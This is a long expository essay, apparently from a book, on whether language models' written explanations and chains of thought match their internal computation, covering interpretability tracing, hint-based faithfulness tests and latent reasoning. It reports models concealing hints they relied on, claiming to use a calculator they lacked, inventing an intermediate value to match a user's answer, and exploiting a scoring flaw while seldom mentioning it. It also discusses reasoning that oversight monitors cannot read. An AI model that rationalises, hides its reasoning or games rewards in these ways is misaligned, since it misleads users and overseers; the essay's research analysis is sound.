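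Proofs are a partial exception. When a model writes a proof for the Mathematical Olympiad, a judge can check each line, and if every line follows from the ones before it, the theorem is proved, whatever happened inside the network. The judge then knows that the reasoning on the page is good, but doesn't yet know whether the model found the proof by going through those steps.

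## A sum explained wrongly: what a model says it did and what it did

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, it wrote 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and anyone can check that the steps lead to the answer. But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the activations that produced the 95 and found that the model had used a different method.

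### Two routes to 95

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to many unrelated tasks. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the language model. This second network contains 30 million units called *features*, and its training encourages it to use only a few of them at a time. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by looking at passages of text that activate it. For sums, the team could be more systematic, so they ran all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. One feature was active when a number ended in 9, for example, and another when the total was roughly 92.

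They then worked backwards from the answer, looking for the features that had contributed to 95, then for the features that had contributed to those, and so on back to the question. They found two main routes. In one, features for the rough size of the two numbers led to a feature for totals near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for totals ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, since a total near 92 could be 90 or 94, and a total ending in 5 could be 35. Together they point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

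The model's explanation is partly right, because the network did use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, as most people do. But the researchers found no step that corresponds to carrying a 1. They also checked the conversation in which the model explained itself, and the same features had produced the 95 there.

The explanation therefore works as a *justification* of the answer, but not as a history of how the model got it.

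Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by predicting people's written explanations, which mostly describe the school method. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights whenever it predicted a wrong total. These are separate skills, and a model can get good at both without basing its explanations on its calculations.

### How far to trust the tracing

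The tracing describes the imitation, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original network. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as we would expect if the route for rough size still worked but the last digit now came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments confirm that the two routes affect the answer separately, but not that the tracing is right in every detail.

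Text that contains no sums gave better evidence that the researchers had labelled the features correctly. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998.

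Still, Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The imitation doesn't fully reproduce the original's activations, and nobody can interpret the difference. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the network draws on at each point, and doesn't explain how the network selects them.

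*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises a more specific worry about this type of imitation. In a toy network whose workings the researchers knew, the imitation replaced a long chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts that gave the same results. The pressure to use few features encouraged this. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. This casts some doubt on the addition result, because carrying is a chain of steps and the tracing found shortcuts that run side by side.

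I would be more worried if the finding depended on this tool alone.

But Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite several teams who studied addition in other models with other methods and also found rough estimates working alongside exact rules for the last digits. The interventions also changed the original network's answers, not just the imitation's. So the evidence for the two routes is good. The evidence that the model does nothing like carrying is weaker, because the method may have missed something. Beckmann and Queloz mention a further mechanism that gives the last two digits of the total, and they think working in steps of 10 and 100 somewhat resembles carrying.

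### Planting a hint

Tracing takes a lot of work and requires access to the model's weights, so most research on models' explanations uses only text. This research mainly concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines *faithfulness* as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model used.

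In the most common test, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, and then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and three colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude multiple-choice questions with a hint toward one answer. In one condition, the prompt began with worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but only one of 426 explanations for answers that followed the hint mentioned it.

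One of their questions was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about sport. Normally the model reasoned that Rooney is a footballer and that people do shoot from outside the 18-yard box, so the sentence is plausible. After the examples that favoured (A), it wrote that "the eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or to golf, and concluded that the sentence was implausible. Someone who read only the second explanation would think the model didn't know much about football.

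Those models had not received the later kind of training that rewards correct answers after long written reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. They corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. One hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude acknowledged using this 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent.

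The chains of thought that left out the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so brevity does not seem to explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on tasks where it could get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but on most of these tasks it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2 per cent of its chains of thought.

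More recent studies found higher rates for R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8 per cent, almost double Chen's figure, and another study from 2025, which tested only hints that appealed to someone's opinion, reports 59 per cent. These rates depend on which questions and hints the researchers choose and on what they count as mentioning the hint, so the higher figures don't show that R1 became more honest. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that a professor favours D and that it will check, then finds other reasons for D. A lenient judge would count this as mentioning the hint, but a strict one would not, because the model never admits that the hint influenced its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, another recent paper, examines how much the choice of judge affects the results.

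Other papers also report omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) concludes that models systematically underreport hints, and it describes cases from earlier research in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question although one had changed its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares a model's reasoning text with the final answer that users read. A hint may appear in the reasoning text but not in the answer, so someone who reads only the answer may miss it.

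Unfaithful reasoning can appear even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* tested models on pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be bad, and it seems the model was biased towards an answer and then produced an argument for it. GPT-4o mini did this on 13 per cent of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7 per cent. The rates were much lower for models trained to reason at length, at 0.37 per cent for R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

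R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet do badly on one test and very well on the other because the tests measure different things. A model can leave a hint out of its explanation without contradicting itself on questions that contain no hint. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank's point that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside.

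### Working back from the answer

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it used a hint. They gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't work out this cosine without a tool. When the user suggested no answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers add that it may have done some calculation they couldn't see.

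When the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. Tracing showed that the model got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number it was about to multiply the cosine by. It then presented 0.8 as a step on the way to 4. The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to match.

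On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, and the tracing showed that it really had used the square root of 64. The two chains of thought look equally plausible. However, Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and couldn't explain why the model relied on the user's answer on the harder problem.

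### When leaving something out is harmless

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. Consider a doctor who reads in a referral letter that a colleague suspects gout. She tests fluid from the patient's toe joint, finds crystals and diagnoses gout. Her notes describe the crystals but not the letter. They are incomplete, but they report her reasoning truthfully. Without the letter, she might not have thought to test the fluid, so the letter could have changed her diagnosis *through* the steps she wrote down.

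The same is true of sentences in general. "It's three o'clock" doesn't mention the afternoon, but that doesn't make it false. If an explanation had to list everything that affects a network's answer to be faithful, no written explanation could be, because billions of weights contribute to the answer.

This is a good reply to anyone who counts every omission as a lie, but it is less convincing in the worst cases. The model that discussed Rooney gave a bad argument for an answer that the hint had suggested. It hadn't reached that answer by noticing something true that it would otherwise have missed. The 0.8 was worse, because the model presented it as an independent result. So we need to know whether the written steps mention the hint, whether they are sound, and whether the answer depends on them.

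Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by changing the steps. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them, and then had the model give its answer. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning contains a serious mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the text. The results varied widely between tasks. On some, the models nearly always gave the same answer they would have given without any written reasoning.

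This makes sense, because a model that can give the sum of 36 and 59 as its next word doesn't need to write anything first. But the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute before producing the next token. If a long calculation takes more steps than that, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back, as we do in long division. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind called these two uses of a chain of thought rationalisation and computation. Their experiments suggested that models are much less able to hide what they are doing when they need the written steps.

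A team at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with a variation on Chen's experiment. They made some hints so complicated that the model had to calculate which answer they pointed to. When the model couldn't do the calculation without writing it out, its chain of thought almost always showed that it was using the hint. So a model may fail to mention a professor's opinion, which it can follow without calculating anything, and still reveal a complicated plan.

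That is reassuring only as long as models need to write these steps. A more capable network can do more before it writes anything, and engineers can build models that do long calculations without putting them into words. The written steps may also become harder to read. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning text had become less informative to the people and programs that monitor it for signs of trouble.

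### Four identical pairs of stockings

People also misreport why they did things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by citing qualities of the stockings, such as the knit. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

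Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their behaviour by using common ideas about what would be a sensible reason for it. As evidence, they cited studies in which people guessed what would influence someone in a given situation, and the guesses closely matched the reports of those who had been in it. Lindsey and colleagues say much the same about Claude, which explains how it did a sum by describing how people normally add.

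In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

Critics have questioned how much the stocking experiment shows. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and, finding no difference, settled on the last one they had examined. If so, the position as such didn't influence them and they were partly correct to deny that it had, though they were still wrong about the knit.

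People describe their thinking more accurately while it is happening. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon reviewed studies in which people talked while they solved problems. They concluded that such reports are fairly reliable about whatever a person is attending to, and that later explanations are less reliable. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in her head can usually tell us whether she carried a 1 or added 60 and took 1 away, because she had to keep the intermediate result in mind, but she can't tell us how she knew that 6 and 9 make 15.

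A chain of thought looks more like talking while solving a problem than like an explanation afterwards, and that comparison is fair when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. Otherwise, the order is misleading, because the model may already favour an answer when it begins to write. The reasoning then explains a choice the network has largely made, even though it appears before the answer.

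If models' reports about themselves never depended on what happened inside them, models would differ in kind from people, whose reports go wrong but often draw on some memory of the event. Claude's explanation of the sum seems to have come entirely from what it had learned about addition. When a model writes an explanation, it can still use the lists of numbers its layers computed for earlier tokens, which don't fade as a shopper's memory does. But training may have given the model little reason to use them when explaining itself.

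There is some evidence that models can use information about their own internal states. Later in 2025, Lindsey inserted the activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into Claude while it was answering an unrelated question. He had told the model that he might do this and asked whether it noticed anything. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 reported and named the inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. This is far too unreliable to justify trusting a model's account of its own reasoning. But if the result holds up, models differ from people in degree, although the difference is large for now.

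### Concepts, facts and principles

A wrong explanation doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition. Haiku got the right answer by a method that works for many other sums, and the method it described also works. To find out what a model understands, we need to look at how it does things as well as what it writes about them. We can describe the results using Beckmann and Queloz's account, in which understanding consists in grasping connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which depends on a different kind of organisation in the network.

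*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the many ways one thing can appear. The main example is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages or described it without naming it, and when the model received a photograph of it. Its strongest activations were all for this bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

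A correlation alone would not show that the model has a concept of the bridge, since wet pavements correlate with rain and a pavement has no concept of rain. The researchers therefore forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and sweeping cables. So the rest of the network uses the feature as a sign of the bridge. Whether this means the feature represents the bridge depends on one's theory of representation, and Beckmann and Queloz argue that it meets the conditions of several leading theories.

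*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeping track of facts that change. Beckmann and Queloz's example of the second ability is a small network called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, each move can turn over several of the opponent's discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network only on lists of moves. It learned to continue them with legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training.

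They then trained separate programs, called *probes*, to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probe misread only 1.7 per cent of squares. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes also worked if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, so both teams altered the activations to represent a different board. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

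*Principled understanding* means grasping a rule that connects many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained another small network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

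When the researchers examined it, they found that it turned each number into an angle. To add *a* and *b*, it combined their angles using the rule that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then gave each possible answer *c* a score of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* is a whole number that says how many times the circle goes round. The score is highest, at 1, for the correct answer. With *k* = 1, however, the answers on either side score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. With a larger *k*, the neighbours score lower, but some answers further away score nearly as high as the correct one. The network added up the scores for five values of *k*, and only the correct answer did well on all of them.

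A table of memorised sums would have given the same answers on the training data. Nanda and colleagues could tell when the network had stopped relying on such a table by looking inside the network. They tested how well it did with the parts that carried out the trigonometry disabled, and then with everything else disabled instead. Text alone can't provide this kind of evidence, although testing the network on new sums had already suggested the same conclusion.

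It is still an odd sort of understanding, since the small network can't explain what it is doing or do anything else. Haiku can explain carrying to a child, but it doesn't seem to carry when it adds. We expect a person who understands addition to be able to explain the method she uses, and to use that explanation to find mistakes in her own sums. Beckmann and Queloz count the small network's method as understanding because it connects many facts under one principle. Someone who thinks understanding also requires the ability to explain or correct oneself could accept all their evidence and still disagree that the network understands addition.

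Beckmann and Queloz add that a network may have learned many principles in training without being able to discover new ones when given a new problem. They cite models' difficulties with ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. That evidence is already dated, because the foundation that runs the test has since verified scores of about 98 per cent on the original version, though later versions are harder.

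Their other reservation, that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, has held up better. A model has room for many mechanisms, good and bad, and tends to use several at once. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a Claude model used one mechanism that favoured sports in general and another that linked Jordan to basketball. Even Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its picture of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then.

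The mechanisms that reason correctly don't always determine a model's answer. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that handles the form of an argument correctly, and others that respond to whether its content is believable. Models are more likely to accept "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits" than an argument from "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions" to "Some apples are institutions". Beckmann and Queloz treat both as valid, although the second also needs the assumption that there are some apples. A model that accepts the first argument may have followed its logic, or may just have recognised that apples are fruits.

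## Reasoning in vectors: computation that is never put into words

Language models normally write out the steps of any calculation that is too long for one pass through their layers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought") that skips the writing. The network still makes several passes, but the software carries a vector, or list of numbers, from one pass to the next instead of a word. Engineers call this kind of computation *latent reasoning*, and it leaves no text to read.

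### One step, with and without a word

Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, in which each layer computes 768 numbers for each token. Suppose the model is about to take its first reasoning step on a logic puzzle about someone called Alex, who belongs to several made-up categories.

| | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| End of the pass | The last layer gives 768 numbers for the latest position | The same |
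| Scoring | The network turns them into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens | Skipped |
| Choosing | The software picks one token, such as the start of "lempus" | Skipped |
| Next input | The fixed list of 768 numbers that stands for that token | The 768 numbers from the last layer |

The last layer produces a vector *h*, from which the network can compute a probability for each possible next token. In ordinary generation, the software picks a token *x*, and the next input is that token's fixed vector, *e*(*x*). If one token has a probability of 40 per cent and another 35, and the software picks the first, the next input is the same as if the first had a probability of 99 per cent. In Coconut, the next input is *h* itself, so the second token can still affect what follows.

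To teach the network to use such inputs, Hao and colleagues first trained it on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the written steps one at a time, starting from the first and using one or two latent steps for each, until only the answer remained in words. At each stage, they scored the network only on how well it predicted the remaining text, so a latent step didn't have to encode the sentence it replaced as long as it helped with what came next. The network seems to have needed the written steps to learn to reason in latent ones, because when they went straight to the final stage, it did no better than a network that had never seen any reasoning.

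### What the vectors added

They tested the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. In a ProsQA puzzle, the model must use statements like "Every grimpus is a rorpus" to work out which of two categories Alex belongs to. Many chains of statements don't lead to the answer, so it helps to explore several. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

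| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with an identical "pause" token for each latent step | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Hao and colleagues explain the success on ProsQA as a *breadth-first search*, in which the vector keeps several options open at once. To look for this, they interrupted the latent steps and checked how probable each category was as the model's next output. In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories. After one latent step, "lempus" was the most probable, at 0.33. After two, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach through "grimpus" but not through "lempus". A model that had to write down the most probable category after the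 first step would have chosen "lempus" and started on the wrong path.

The fourth row of the table makes this explanation doubtful. A pause token is the same every time, so it can't carry a set of open options back into the network, yet the model with pause tokens did almost as well. The staged training must account for nearly all of the improvement on ProsQA. The vectors did help in mathematics, where Coconut beat the pause tokens by ten points, though it was still nine points behind written reasoning. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests why writing might help there. Choosing a token commits the model to one path, which makes an early mistake more harmful but keeps the calculation exact, since a model that has written "21" continues from exactly 21.

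Later results mostly count against the search interpretation. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) retrained Coconut on ProsQA and found that the vectors collapsed to one option instead of holding several. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Coconut gained nothing from training on several correct solutions to each problem, though a model that can hold several paths should benefit from such training. It also cites an analysis of Soft Thinking, a method that feeds the network a weighted average of several tokens' vectors. In that analysis, the network behaved much as if it had received only the most probable token's vector.

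There is some evidence of real progress from step to step. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that categories further along the chain tend to gain support at later latent steps, with a correlation of 0.833. But further steps could still displace the right answer after it had taken the lead, and reversals were about as common as corrections (15.6 and 16.1 per cent). A correlation like this also doesn't show that the vectors carry the reasoning, since a network that didn't use them might produce it too. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) therefore tests such interpretations of latent steps against controls, and cites several other teams who suspect that the models use shortcuts.

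Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested the vectors by swapping them between questions. They trained four larger models to use latent steps and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 60.9 per cent right with its own vectors and 61.0 per cent with vectors from other questions. When they swapped written reasoning instead, its score fell from 62.8 to 43.4 per cent. They conclude that the latent steps are placeholders.

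That claim is a little too strong. The models had learned their latent steps on ProntoQA, and a model can often answer a question about law or biology from memory. The vectors evidently did very little on these questions, but they might do more in arithmetic, where Coconut did better than pause tokens. The comparison may also exaggerate the importance of written reasoning, because a chain of thought taken from another question can include that question's answer, which the model may copy.

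### How much a vector could hold

A choice of one token from 50,000 carries at most

log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits,

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. It carries less if some tokens are more likely than others, as they nearly always are. Llama 3 8B computes 4,096 numbers for each token. If each number takes up 16 bits, the list occupies

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

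which is as much as about 4,200 tokens, or some 3,000 English words. It would be easy to conclude that a latent step can contain thousands of times more thought than a written one.

But 65,536 bits is the space the vector takes up, and it may carry much less information than that. An uncompressed photograph of a blank wall takes up as much space as one of a crowded street. The network computes its vector from the text, so it can't produce more different vectors than there are different texts. There are at most 50,000²⁰ questions of 20 tokens, so the vector at the end of such a question carries at most 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits. Further latent steps don't raise this limit, because the network computes each one deterministically from the earlier ones. They may still be useful, since reasoning makes explicit what already followed from the question, and counting bits doesn't measure that.

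The later layers also ignore most differences between vectors. Changing the last of the 16 bits in every number would produce a new vector but almost certainly the same answer. How much content the model uses depends on how many of these differences affect what it does next. In Soft Thinking, little seems to matter beyond which token is most probable.

Written reasoning is also less of a bottleneck than 15.6 bits per step suggests, because later positions can still use the activations from earlier ones. Only the results from the network's top layers have to pass through the chosen token to get back to the bottom layer. So even a model that writes out its reasoning carries forward a good deal of information that its readers can't see.

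### A thought as what the model might go on to say

To find out whether a vector can replace written reasoning, one first has to say what it would have to preserve. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, base their definition on everything the model might output after a given text, together with the probability of each output. They call a set of latent thoughts *valid* if it meets two conditions:

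- Replacing a piece of text with its latent thought leaves the probabilities of everything that follows unchanged.
- Two texts have the same latent thought exactly when they lead the model to the same distribution of outputs.

Once the model has finished its answer, the thought depends only on the answer's meaning, so "13 is prime because no integer from 2 to 12 divides it" and "13 has no divisors other than 1 and itself" correspond to the same thought. Before the model answers, the thought includes any uncertainty about what to answer. If the model would answer "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent, a valid latent thought has to preserve that split. People do not need to be able to interpret the vector.

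This definition builds in a form of Parallelism. If two texts would lead the model to the same outputs with the same probabilities, they can't correspond to different thoughts, so any difference between thoughts must show somewhere in the model's language. That is close to the expressibility version, but it follows from the definition, not from evidence about models. The exhaustion version does not follow, because a single "yes" leaves out the 30 per cent chance of "no", and only the whole range of possible answers, with their probabilities, gives the thought in full. The structure version doesn't follow either, because the vector need not have parts that correspond to words.

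Dummett might have liked the definition, since it identifies thoughts through the use of sentences. It is reasonable for Seddik and Fard, who want to check whether vectors can do the job of written reasoning, because only the effect on the output matters for that. But nobody could use it to show that models have no thoughts beyond what they can say, because it rules out such thoughts from the start.

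Seddik and Fard prove that validity is equivalent to four properties, and they tested six methods for those properties. Three of the methods used models with no special training in latent reasoning, and one of these fed the last layer's numbers back into the model, as Coconut does. The other three methods, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, involved such training. Seddik and Fard did not test the version of Coconut that Hao and colleagues trained.

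| Property | What the vector has to do | Three untrained methods | CODI and SIM-CoT | CoLaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Affect later text as the written reasoning would | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Minimality | Keep what the answer needs and drop the rest of the question | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Separability | Differ when the answers differ in meaning | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stability | Ignore the wording and preserve uncertainty | Fail | Pass | Pass |

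For causality, they measured how far the model's predictions with the vector, *D*(vector), and with nothing at all, *D*(nothing), were from its predictions with the written reasoning. They then calculated

*R* = 1 − *D*(vector) / *D*(nothing).

*R* is 1 if the vector does everything the text did and 0 if it does no better than having no vector. A method passed if its score was nearer to 1 than to the score of a random vector. This standard is much easier to meet than leaving every probability unchanged, so a method can pass without its vectors meeting the definition. The tests also cover only part of stability, because none measures whether the vector is unaffected by wording.

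The untrained methods did about as well with a vector from a different question, so their vectors hardly reflected the reasoning about the question at hand. On school mathematics problems, CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the effect of the written reasoning and clearly beat both the random vector and the vector from another question. This is the best evidence so far that latent steps can carry reasoning about a particular problem. It also suggests that Zhang and colleagues' result does not hold for every method or task.

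All six methods failed the test of minimality, in which Seddik and Fard gave the model a vector and asked it for the answer or the original question. The model could recover little of either, so the methods didn't fail because their vectors were full of irrelevant detail. This fits the point about containers but isn't conclusive, because the test relies on the model putting the vector's content into words. A vector could also fail if the model uses content that it can't report.

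### From a spider to an ant

Ordinary models also take steps without writing them, within a single pass. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic published a way to find some of these steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the last layer at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 passages of text. In symbols, the average for layer ℓ is the matrix

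*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ,

which mathematicians call a Jacobian. Applying it to an activation and then scoring the tokens as usual gives a list of the words that this activation generally inclines the model to say. The averaging matters because it removes effects that occur in only one passage.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this method, the *Jacobian lens*, showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the component for "spider" with an equal amount of the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, each with a randomly chosen substitute of the same type, the answer changed to match the substitute in 70 per cent of cases. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively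 later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

Here the model uses a concept to reach its answer but doesn't mention it. A sentence could easily have described this step, so the case doesn't count against the claim that sentences can express the whole of a thought.

These word-like representations account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, and typically about 25 of them are active at once at any one position and layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, specifying which 25 are active takes about 307 bits, and recording how strongly each is active takes more. Yet they matter a great deal for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues used a different method to find the representation of each unspoken concept, then split it into a word-like part and a much larger remainder. Swapping the word-like part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in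 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they kept the word-like part from changing in response.

Other tasks don't seem to need the word-like part. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it carried on in Spanish, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width although the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke lines.

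The team also suppressed the ten most active word-like components at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over a wide enough range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell close to zero, but the model could still write fluently and judge whether a text was positive or negative. It did much better on school mathematics when it could write out the steps, presumably because the text then held results it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

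The lens can only find concepts that have a one-token name, so everything it finds is easy to name. It gives a list of words, not a sentence. A thought in Frege's sense must be true or false, but "spider", "legs" and "eight" are neither, and the lens doesn't show how the model relates them. It would give "dog", "bit" and "man" for both "a dog bit a man" and "a man bit a dog". The results therefore support a correspondence between words and parts of the model's processing, but provide little evidence about whether that processing has the structure of a sentence.

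Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the *global workspace*, which some neuroscientists think makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences, a question that bears on the title of a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

### Thought without a sentence, or no thought at all

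The line breaks don't fit very well with regarding the remaining activity either as thought whose content no sentence gives or as processing that has no such content, like whatever keeps a person upright while she talks. The model keeps track of how long the line is, and it can get this wrong. By the standard of success semantics, it represents that the line has about 46 characters. A sentence can express that information even though it isn't in a word-like form inside the model.

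A better candidate for inexpressible content would be a vector that actually kept several paths open, or one that tracked a pattern people have no concept for. Its exact values might affect the answer in ways no reasonably short description could capture, just as "green" doesn't capture the shade of a lawn. CODI's vectors show that a latent step can have effects specific to one question even when nobody has written the reasoning down.

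A state can carry information and influence the result without being true or false of anything. Evans's Generality Constraint, which requires a thinker to combine ideas freely, offers one way to distinguish such states from parts of a thought. Gurnee and colleagues found some of this freedom in word-like representations. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such swaps worked, or 101 at double strength, which is far from full generality. But whatever keeps the model writing in Spanish did not help it name a Spanish author, so by Evans's standard it is less plausibly part of a thought.

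So in Claude, the representations that look most like parts of thoughts have names. This favours the second answer for much of the rest, but the researchers had searched only for representations with names. They also identified features without using the vocabulary, and some later layers amplified these more strongly than the word-like ones. They take this as a sign that the lens does not detect part of what the model reasons with.

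To make progress, researchers would have to start with representations found without using words and test whether changing one has consistent effects on many tasks. They could then replace it with the best available description and measure how much of its effect the description preserves, as Seddik and Fard did in the other direction. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* already uses a one-word version of this test, which replaces a latent state with the list for its most probable token and compares the result with that of a random change of the same size.

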